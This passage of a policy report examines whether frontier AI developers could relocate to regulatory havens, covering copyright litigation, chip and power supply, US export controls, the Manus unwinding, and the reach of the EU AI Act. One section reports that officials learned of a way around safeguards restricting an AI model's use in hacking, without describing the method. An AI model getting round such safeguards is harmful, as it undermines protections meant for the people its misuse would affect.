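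In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that countries with restrictive rules lose the chance to develop models suited to their own languages and cultures. He treats the choice as a trade-off, because easier access to training data reduces the direct benefits to its owners. He also points out that copyright still applies to what a finished model produces, even in countries that freely allow training. That protects a photographer if a chatbot in France reproduces her picture, but not if the model was only trained on it.

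The copyright exceptions in Japan and Singapore have been available to foreign developers for years, yet the leading models still come from the United States and China. This suggests that copyright law has not determined where frontier developers train. American developers argue that fair use, a flexible exception in US law, already covers training, so they may see little to gain from moving. The supply of chips and electricity probably matters more to them than copyright law.

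### Training in America, sued in London

Stability AI is a London company that makes Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. The photo agency Getty Images sued it in London in 2023, claiming among other things that Stability had infringed copyright by training the model on Getty's photographs. By the trial in 2025, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and dropped that claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. Much of the training had taken place in the United States.

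The High Court therefore never decided whether training without permission breaks British law. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that companies can train outside the UK and British copyright law "will not reach them". A company could do this while staying in London. But Stability's copying was still subject to American law, and Getty has sued the company in the United States too.

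Getty also tried to use a British rule against importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is one. The rule normally applies to goods such as pirated DVDs. An object made abroad can count if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright, and Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains that Getty applied this test to the model weights. Getty argued that Stability had imported an infringing copy because British users could download the weights.

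The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this on 4 November 2025. As Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) explains, she accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy. But she found that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store copies of the photographs. Getty did win a limited claim over its trademarks.

In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt 2025). Getty took the question to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

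A win for Getty would make foreign training much less useful to a company that wants to distribute its model in Britain. Bringing the model into the country would then subject the company to British law, as a port call does for a foreign ship. The rule might still not apply to a company that kept the weights on a server abroad and sent only the model's answers to British users, since it would be harder to argue that the company had imported anything.

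### Song lyrics in Munich

A week after the English ruling, on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court reached a different conclusion about what a model can contain. It ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and that both the memorisation and the chatbot's reproduction of the lyrics infringed copyright (RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*). The case was brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 composers, songwriters and publishers. The court also held that the German exception for text and data mining did not apply (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*).

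According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop and to disclose information, and left damages to be decided later. MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending there and names both OpenAI's Irish subsidiary and its American company as defendants.

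The two rulings may not conflict as much as they seem to. GEMA showed that ChatGPT reproduced particular lyrics, whereas the English judge found no copies of Getty's photographs in Stable Diffusion. A model might memorise a few songs almost word for word and keep nothing recognisable of most other works. Still, the Munich ruling is much worse for a developer that hopes to benefit from training abroad. If the model contains a copy of a work, every new set of the weights is another copy of that work, and the developer may infringe copyright wherever it puts one. An answer that repeats the lyrics to a user in Germany is a further infringement.

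The EU's highest court has yet to decide its first case on generative AI. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over how its chatbot, Gemini, used the publisher's news articles. The example in the case is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Gemini's summary gave the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned.

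Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advises the court not to answer the Hungarian judges' questions about training, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on these articles. When Gemini fetches an article from a website to answer a question, he sees this as an online use of the article. The EU's special right for press publishers can regulate that use without breaching the principle that copyright is territorial. Google could infringe that right if Gemini got past a paywall or copied an article's wording so closely that readers no longer needed the original. His opinion does not bind the court, though its judges often follow such advice.

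### The AI Act's copyright duty

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, including models trained abroad, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must provide a way to find and respect copyright owners' opt-outs. Companies must also publish a summary of their training data, which could help owners check whether a developer ignored their opt-outs.

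Recital 106, part of the act's introductory text, implies that the duty applies even if all the training took place outside the EU. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) explains that this is meant to prevent regulatory arbitrage, in which a company gains an advantage in Europe by training where copyright is weaker. The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais told MLex that the recital creates more confusion than clarity. He objects that local copyright law governs training abroad, even if the developer later sells the model in Europe. His *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025) examines whether the act improperly extends EU law beyond Europe's borders.

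On a narrow reading, the developer needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but that law does not cover copying in Singapore, so the developer may ignore the Lyon photographer's opt-out there. On a broad reading, the developer must leave her pictures out of the training data if it wants to sell the model in the EU. The recital supports the broad reading, but the article that creates the duty does not mention where training takes place. Under EU law, a recital can help judges interpret an article but cannot create a duty of its own.

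Even under the broad reading, the copying in Singapore would not breach French copyright. The photographer could complain to the European Commission, which enforces this part of the act and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. She could not use the act to claim damages for copyright infringement. The duty is a condition of selling in Europe. Port inspectors similarly apply safety conventions to ships whose flag states never joined them.

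Such a condition could influence training everywhere, because training a large model is expensive and a developer that wants European customers may prefer to train one model that respects European opt-outs rather than two. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which includes commitments on respecting opt-outs, but Meta refused to sign. A developer that valued the extra data more than its European sales could withhold its model from the EU, as Meta did with its multimodal models.

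## Chips, power and capital: what a host would have to supply

Liberia opened its ship register with a new law and a contract, and a company in the United States did most of the work. By contrast, a host that wanted frontier developers to train models on its territory would need a site that uses as much electricity as a large city.

Epoch AI, a research group that sizes data centres from satellite images and permits, estimates that the largest AI site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment usually add another 20 to 50 per cent. San Diego, by comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, and its chips can do the work of about 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit of computing power. These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers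 ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Colossus 2 reached 946 megawatts in June 2026, 16 months after builders began clearing land. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, took 32 months to reach 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 got its power quickly from gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. The turbines may be there because approval was faster, as Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests. If so, lighter rules attracted part of the project, but only to a neighboring state.

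A new host would also have to keep up with the growth of the largest sites. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would grow about elevenfold during a two-year building project. The sites now under construction suggest slower growth. Meta's Hyperion, for example, should have about two and a half times the present capacity of Colossus 2 when it is finished in 2028.

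A developer may not need a whole site to train one model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo proposing a joint AI project for mid-sized countries, projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading cluster of chips would cost $5.7 billion in 2026. Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 had reached $35.8 billion by June, but it covers the whole site and may not count the same things as the cluster figure. Frontier developers also need compute for experiments and for serving customers, so the size of a whole site is a fair guide to what they would want from a host.

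### The same site in a small country

The table compares four small economies with Colossus 2, which stood at 946 megawatts and a cost of $35.8 billion in June 2026. The national figures are round numbers for the mid-2020s.

| Country | Peak electricity demand | Site's IT power as a share of peak demand | GDP | Site's cost as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 130 MW | 730% | $7 billion | 510% |
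| Malta | 660 MW | 140% | $27 billion | 130% |
| Iceland | 2,400 MW | 40% | $35 billion | 100% |
| Panama | 2,100 MW | 45% | $90 billion | 40% |

To become an AI haven, the Cayman Islands would need more than seven times their present electricity supply, not counting cooling. Iceland, though not much of a haven, shows how a small country can attract industry that needs a lot of power. Most of its electricity comes from dams built over several decades, and aluminium smelters use more than half of the total.

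A site can generate its own power instead of relying on the local grid. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the developers of the largest proposed AI campuses intend to build their own off-grid power. A site on an island could do the same with gas turbines, but tankers would have to bring the fuel. Foreign investors could pay for the site, so the host wouldn't have to.

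Those investors would need a lot of confidence in the host. Unlike a shipowner changing flags, a data centre owner who left would have to abandon the buildings and the power plant, and would lose months of work while moving the chips. Once the site was running, the government could raise its charges, much as it could raise taxes on a working copper mine. A host that hoped to attract more sites would have a reason to keep its promises, but a very small country might have room for only one.

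Larger hosts already have big sites. One in the Malaysian state of Johor had the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s in January 2026. The Emirati company G42 is building another in the United Arab Emirates for OpenAI, and Epoch AI expects it to reach the equivalent of 250,000 H100s in December and 2 million by 2028. The Emirates have gas, land and large investment funds, so they can supply much more of what a frontier developer needs than Malta or the Cayman Islands can, but they still have to import the chips.

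### Which governments can cut off the chips

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Japanese companies supply other tools and materials, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The government of any of these countries could interrupt the supply.

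The United States has the widest powers. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to chips made abroad with American technology, so an Nvidia chip can need an American licence even if it ships directly from Taiwan to the buyer. Since 2022 the United States has also worked with the Netherlands and Japan to keep chipmaking tools from China, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

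China shows how hard it is to make up for a restricted supply of chips. It has plenty of electricity and capital, and its own chip industry. Yet Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's large site at Horinger, which uses Huawei's own chips, at 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A small host would have no chip industry of its own.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the rule would have limited most countries to AI chips equivalent to about 50,000 H100s each, unless they got special approval for more. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

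The rule that rescinded it also added new limits. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes these countries in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the list. Exports to the Emirates need a licence under an older requirement.

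Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from the licence requirement in the five countries if the exporter reports the sale. This undermines the idea of Singapore as a flag of convenience, because an American developer can put chips in a Singapore data centre without a licence but loses the exemption if it moves its headquarters there.

### Could allies take in Anthropic?

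Abecassis and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute was in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 5 per cent in the European Union. These shares are approximate because they come from a count of known AI supercomputers, which misses many chips. New construction seems unlikely to change this distribution soon, since North America had 80 per cent of the power planned in the giant data centre proposals that Uptime Intelligence identified in 2025.

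This distribution became a practical question in early 2026. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon led the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to announce that he would declare the company a supply chain risk, and some Europeans suggested that it move to Europe. In March, Leicht replied in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that no group of allied democracies could soon supply the compute and capital needed to host it.

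Leicht compared Europe's entire public stock of AI chips, about 57,000, with the campus that Amazon was building for Anthropic at New Carlisle, which was planned to reach roughly 2.2 gigawatts. By October the campus had reached 1,037 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 818,000 H100s, at a cost of $39.3 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). Even if each European chip matched an H100, Europe's stock would amount to 7 per cent of the campus's computing capacity. A single update to Epoch's database at the end of October raised the recorded capacity of another Anthropic site, Lake Mariner in New York state, by four times Europe's stock.

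Europe plans to build more, including five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each. Abecassis and colleagues expected them by 2027, but Leicht thought 2028 was the earliest possible date. The chips OpenAI has recently been installing at its site in Abilene, Texas, are each about as powerful as two and a half H100s. If the gigafactories used chips that powerful, all five together would have less computing power than Colossus 2 has today.

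On capital, Leicht argues that Anthropic needed American investors and wanted to be the first large AI company to sell shares to the public. A move would have forced it to reassure investors again and probably to list on a smaller stock exchange, after OpenAI. Developers also have little time to spare. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), observes that a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. Ball adds that investors in $100 billion data centres are counting on customers worldwide. A developer whose move put some of those customers at risk would find it harder to borrow.

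Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about mid-sized countries. They argue that a group of them could produce frontier models by pooling chips, data and researchers, as European countries pooled their efforts in Airbus. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But their joint public project would take years, and they accept that it would not match American spending at first. Leicht was asking whether a company could move without falling behind its rivals in the next year or two, so both could be right. Neither view offers much hope for a single small host, since Abecassis and colleagues think none of these countries could bear the cost alone without something like a wartime economy.

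Leicht wants American developers to put a sizeable minority of their compute and business in allied democracies. He suggests that governments attract them with the kinds of offers a haven makes: public contracts, lower taxes, faster permits for power plants and copyright rules at least as permissive as America's. One benefit he sees for the host is leverage, because the government could shut down a developer's data centre if the developer stopped supplying its latest model to the country. That gives developers a reason to hesitate, although Leicht points out that a developer with everything in America faces the same risk there.

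### A head office in a haven and rented chips elsewhere

A developer could avoid most of these problems by renting chips. Anthropic uses chips that belong to Amazon at New Carlisle, and it also rents from SpaceXAI, a direct rival. measuredai reports in *xAI's Colossus Cluster* that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or a little over $5 an hour for each, under an agreement running until May 2029. A developer chartered and headquartered in Malta could in principle sign the same contract. Malta would then need to supply only offices and a legal system, which it already has.

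This is the best case for an AI haven at the frontier, because it separates the legal address from the physical site. It also gives others much power over the developer. After the first three months, either side can end the SpaceXAI agreement with 90 days' notice, and no other supplier is likely to have 325,000 spare chips in that time. Investors might reasonably ask for a safer contract before lending $15 billion a year, more than half of Malta's GDP, to pay the rent.

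The government where the chips are located also has power over the developer. HavenCo's customers could put their servers out of a judge's reach but remained within it themselves. A Maltese developer that rented chips in Tennessee would have the opposite problem. An American court could not easily jail its managers, but it could order the data centre to switch off the machines or hand over the data stored on them.

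The developer could reduce its dependence on any one country by renting chips in several, such as Malaysia, Portugal and the Emirates. But the most powerful chips in all three would probably be American designs, and their owners would need American permission, or at least goodwill, to get more.

Leicht thought that Washington could "quite easily" use export controls to stop a departed Anthropic from using American data centres. The law was less clear. The sponsors of a Senate bill on remote access had complained in December that the Bureau of Industry and Security had "no authority to require a license" for it (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). But the government had other ways to put pressure on Anthropic and its suppliers, so Leicht was probably right that Washington could stop the company.

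### American rules on remote access

For years American export controls covered the sale of a chip but not the rental of its computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore use them in a data centre abroad. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was selling Chinese companies this kind of access.

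Congress tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau restrict remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July.

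The bureau acted without waiting for the bill. Its November rule relies on the bureau's existing authority over chip deliveries. Suppose a Singapore company orders chips for a data centre in Johor and plans to rent them to a Beijing developer. The supplier now needs a licence if it knows the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 760 H100s, or one two-thousandth of Colossus 2. Linked data centres count together, so a landlord cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work between them.

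Data centres that already provide this much compute to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that the bureau's main threat over chips already in place is to withhold the next delivery, which is serious for data centres that have to keep buying new chips to stay competitive.

A charter in a haven does not help a Chinese developer, because the rule depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. In May the bureau had confirmed the same test for buying chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Cayman subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese. A company might try to move its real headquarters, but data centres must also check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership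 or control.

The remote-access rule does not stop an American or European developer from moving to Malta and renting chips, but Washington could make such a move much harder by adding Malta to the countries whose companies need permission. The bureau has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip limits for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. Malta could lose far more from those measures than it would earn from one developer's head office.

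## Governments that stop AI firms from leaving, 2025 and 2026

No American frontier developer has yet tried to leave the United States, so it is uncertain what Washington would do. Manus, a Chinese start-up, moved to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to Meta, but the Chinese government made the two companies reverse the sale.

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks such as research or coding with little supervision. The agent runs largely on models that other companies trained, so Manus never needed a huge data centre of its own and was much easier to move than a frontier developer.

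### How Manus left China

Xiao Hong founded Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, in China in 2022. It launched Manus in March 2025, and a month later the US venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at nearly $500 million. US rules that took effect in January 2025 barred some investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others. According to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026), the US Treasury raised questions about Benchmark's investment, and Manus moved almost immediately after.

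Zhang (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy in Sydney, describes how Manus moved from Beijing to Singapore. A holding company in the Cayman Islands and an operating company in Singapore replaced the Beijing company at the centre of the group. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in June. Of its 120 employees, 40 core engineers went to Singapore, and Manus laid off the rest.

Manus seems to have moved to Singapore more to change its nationality than to get lighter rules on AI. American investors could fund a Singaporean company more easily than a Chinese one. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, adds that the move could have helped Manus get Nvidia's advanced chips.

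Meta completed its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025. The price was more than $2 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Meta said Manus would have no Chinese owners and would close its remaining operations in China.

### What Beijing could still reach

China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao from Singapore, where they were based, to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country. China's foreign ministry said it had no information about a ban, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

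In a one-sentence order on 27 April, the commission told the companies to unwind the sale but gave no reasons. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a note by the law firm O'Melveny, reports that China had never before reversed a completed deal under its 2021 rules on security reviews of foreign investment. The order referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a company, which the lawyers read as a sign that officials were looking past the Cayman and Singapore companies to the Chinese business behind them.

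China could have used other laws, but they suited the purpose less well. Its export controls cover some AI technology but do not let officials reverse a change of ownership. A competition review would have taken longer and required the regulator to publish its reasons. The security rules it used cover indirect investments and give officials wide discretion.

An order from Beijing is not automatically enforceable in Singapore or California, so China also needed practical leverage over the people and companies involved. It had leverage over the founders, Xiao and Ji, once they were in Beijing. When American prosecutors charged the founders of World Sports Exchange in 1998, those who stayed in Antigua were largely safe. Xiao and Ji might also have been safer in Singapore, though they may have had good reasons not to refuse a summons.

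China's control over the technology was mostly legal. Zhang argues that regulators now judge a technology's nationality by where engineers wrote the code and whose data trained it. Manus's engineers had built the product in China, and changing the company's charter could not alter that. But by April the staff had joined Meta's AI team, so Meta had presumably seen whatever China wanted to keep.

Meta itself had a lot to lose in China, where Semafor puts its advertising revenue at billions of dollars a year. Meta insisted that the purchase had complied with the law, but it prepared to reverse it. Neither company has explained which kind of pressure mattered most. The advertising revenue could explain why Meta gave up a $2 billion purchase, and the travel ban could explain why the founders cooperated.

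### How the sale came undone

By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to stop using the product (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). Early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for about $2 billion (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). Manus told some customers to back up their work because it was about to delete everything they had created since the day Meta bought the company (Manus, *A Note to Our Users*, 2026).

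Manus lost its American buyer because of the order, but its business kept growing. It became independent again on 1 September, still under its founders, and the next month raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, two investment firms with Chinese roots. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) cites a June report that Manus's sales were running at about $500 million a year, up from $100 million when Meta bought it.

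Manus also seems to have kept its base in Singapore. 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, a Hong Kong summary of a Financial Times report from August, describes a plan to lift the travel ban. Regulators had told Manus that they would leave its operations alone once it separated from Meta. Xiao had told staff to expect him back in Singapore soon. The company was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could prepare for a stock market listing in Hong Kong, a process it will not begin before 2027.

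### Did Singapore fail Manus?

Many investors and lawyers concluded that a move to Singapore no longer protects a Chinese company. O'Melveny advises clients to assume that any AI business with Chinese origins may remain within Beijing's reach, wherever it is based. Three other Chinese AI companies, Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai, were reportedly considering dismantling their foreign holding structures.

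Other analysts blame Manus and Meta. Grace Shao, who writes about Chinese AI, told Semafor that companies normally plan such a move as part of how they operate rather than at the last minute. Manus left in a hurry and agreed to sell itself to Meta less than six months later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought any normal person in the business would have known the risk.

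Semafor also reports that Manus obtained Beijing's approval for the move to Singapore. If so, the analysts who attribute China's intervention to the sale have the better explanation. China let the company run from Singapore, acted only when an American competitor absorbed it, and apparently let it stay there afterwards. But Manus still lost much of what it had moved for. Venture investors expect to sell their shares, and a company is worth less to them if the government of a country it has left can still veto the buyer.

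A more careful company might now fail as well. Mandal (2026), in *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again*, describes Chinese rules on overseas investment that took effect on 1 July and give officials a formal basis for reversing some completed foreign deals involving Chinese technology or data. Gordon suggests that Chinese founders may respond by setting up abroad from the start. China would have a weaker claim to a company whose engineers had written all its code in Singapore, but it could still pressure founders with family or business in China.

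Singapore could do little about any of this. It had done what it promised, and nobody disputed that Manus was a Singaporean company. It also has reason to be careful, because China and the United States may object to what its newcomers do. Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge*, wants governments in the region to check who really controls an AI firm, where its technology came from and how it gets its chips. These checks would make a host less useful to companies trying to hide their origins, but probably safer for the rest.

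### Could an American developer leave?

In early 2026, Woodruff argued in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that the president could, and probably would, stop a frontier developer from moving abroad. The essay, from the California AI safety group Redwood Research, considers a developer that wants to escape American power completely, which would mean moving its chips, staff, money and technology. Renting American data centres from abroad would leave it subject to that power.

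Under American export controls, taking a restricted chip out of the country counts as an export even if the same company still owns it. The government could therefore refuse to let a developer ship its own hardware to Malta. People do smuggle chips out, but typically in batches of a few thousand. A frontier developer would have to move millions of chips from a small number of data centres that officials could easily watch.

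The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block the payments a company makes to move abroad. Once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the government can freeze property and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A company moving to Malta would need at least a landlord and a bank there, so some of its payments would fall under the act. Banks, cloud companies and advisers that helped it move would risk prosecution too.

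A desperate developer could abandon its American assets and start again abroad with its staff. Woodruff thinks it would then lose its place at the frontier unless it was already far ahead. Most of its computing power would probably be in American data centres belonging to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It would also lose its American investors. Foreign banks would refuse its business if serving it endangered their own access to the United States, much as they agreed to report Americans' accounts under FATCA to protect that access.

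All this assumes that a president would want to stop the move. Some readers of the essay pointed out that the US government had let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, which does not suggest that it is determined to keep AI at home. Woodruff replies that Nvidia's profits and jobs stay in the United States, and that the government can stop future sales if it changes its mind but would struggle to bring back a company that had left. This seems right, and a famous company's departure would also embarrass a president far more than a shipment of chips would.

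### Three objections

Woodruff assumes that sending model weights abroad would be illegal, but this was doubtful when the essay appeared. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government never enforced it. The emergency act exempts "informational materials", and this exemption helped TikTok persuade judges to block Trump's first attempt to ban it, in 2020. A developer could argue that weights are information too. If it won, it could copy the weights, its most valuable asset, to Malta in an afternoon, although it would still need chips there to run them.

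The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency act does not authorise tariffs, which raises a related objection. Woodruff answers in a footnote that tariffs are taxes, whereas a ban on a transaction is an outright restriction. The act supports this answer, because it expressly lets the president prevent or prohibit transactions. But it also requires a threat that comes largely from outside the United States, and an American company's decision to leave originates inside the country. Woodruff expects courts to accept a broad reading, as they usually have, though the tariff ruling makes that somewhat less certain.

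The most serious objection is that developers replace and add chips so quickly that today's hardware will soon matter little. If a developer doubled its computing power every year and put all its new chips abroad, only an eighth of the total would still be in the United States after three years. It could open foreign offices in the meantime and change its charter last. Much of this is legal now. The Diffusion Rule would have made large American companies keep at least half their computing power at home, but that limit is gone.

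Woodruff expects even a gradual departure to provoke a backlash, and thinks the company would still struggle to separate itself from American banks and cloud providers. The US government could also block the next delivery of chips at any point in those three years. A slow move would therefore work only if no president objected for several years. It might succeed if the company looked like any other multinational until it changed its headquarters, but investors would be taking a large risk by relying on that.

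### The order to withdraw two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even within the United States. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreigners from Americans, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

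According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in hacking. It said the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right.

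The Commerce Department let a few approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Access returned on 1 July.

According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the order probably had more to do with the administration's long feud with Anthropic than with the model. The feud may have influenced the timing, but OpenAI, which was not in a similar dispute, also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models under government pressure that month. This suggests that the administration wanted more control over frontier models in general.

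The order largely answers the objection about weights, although it did not concern a company trying to leave. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended the controls as stating that exports of the two models "no longer" needed a licence. The Commerce Department evidently believes it can impose such a requirement on any model it names, without a general rule on weights. It could use the same power to stop a developer from copying a model to a subsidiary in Malta, or from letting engineers there work on it. Anthropic obeyed within hours and did not go to court, so no judge has yet decided whether the department has this power.

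Officials withdrew the order after 18 days, perhaps because it kept American companies as well as foreign ones from using the models. An order against moving abroad would be easier to maintain, because the developer could keep selling worldwide from California.

The June order also gave developers a new reason to base themselves outside the United States, and customers a new reason to choose developers based elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that foreign businesses learned from the order that they could lose access to American AI overnight. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and run. Z.ai must have trained it well before then, so the order can only have changed the marketing. But Sakana, a Japanese developer, later advertised a model as having "frontier capability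 without the risk of export controls". Some customers may choose a developer in another country to avoid American export controls, even if that country's AI rules are no lighter.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American developers were born abroad. Many of them are now American citizens, so the article is probably wrong to claim that the order locked most engineers out of their own models. The order still affected enough people to make a developer think about where to put its next research office.

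### Why a developer is harder to let go than a ship

In the 1940s the US government let many American-owned ships take Panama's flag because it had more ships than it needed and expected to get the reflagged ones back in a war. It has no such surplus of frontier AI developers. If a developer moved to Malta and later refused to cooperate, the government could not requisition its researchers, and seizing one copy of the model weights would leave the others running. Woodruff notes that the White House's 2025 AI plan called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative". A president who believed that would have much less reason to be relaxed about a developer leaving than officials in the 1940s had to be relaxed about ships taking Panama's flag.

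The data centre that G42 is building for OpenAI in the Emirates may be the closest AI equivalent to those ships, because its owner depends on the US government for new chips. A developer that also wanted to move its headquarters would probably have to offer the US government similar leverage over the whole company. It would then have paid to move while remaining within that government's reach.

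## Rules that follow the customer, 2023 to 2026

If an AI developer's home government let it move to Bermuda, the EU's AI Act would still apply to what it sold to customers in Germany. The act applies to foreign developers mainly because they sell in the European market, so a developer could escape it only by giving up those sales.

### What brings a foreign developer under the AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*, as amended in 2026). It applies even if the product is free, so it covers a Bermuda company that offers a free chatbot in the EU.

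A company can also come under the act without selling any AI in Europe. Suppose a bank in Lyon sends job applications to a firm in Bermuda, which ranks them with its own AI system and sends back a list. The bank uses the system's output in the EU, so the act applies to the Bermudian firm. Otherwise European companies could avoid the act by having the regulated work done offshore. The article refers to output that "is used" in the EU, while the act's introductory text refers to output "intended to be used" there. The difference could matter to a firm whose customer forwards a report to Paris without the firm's knowledge.

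The act exempts research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. A developer could therefore train a model in Bermuda, experiment with it and sell it only in Asia without coming under the act. If development itself is dangerous, for example because thieves might steal the model weights, a rule that depends on European sales may come too late.

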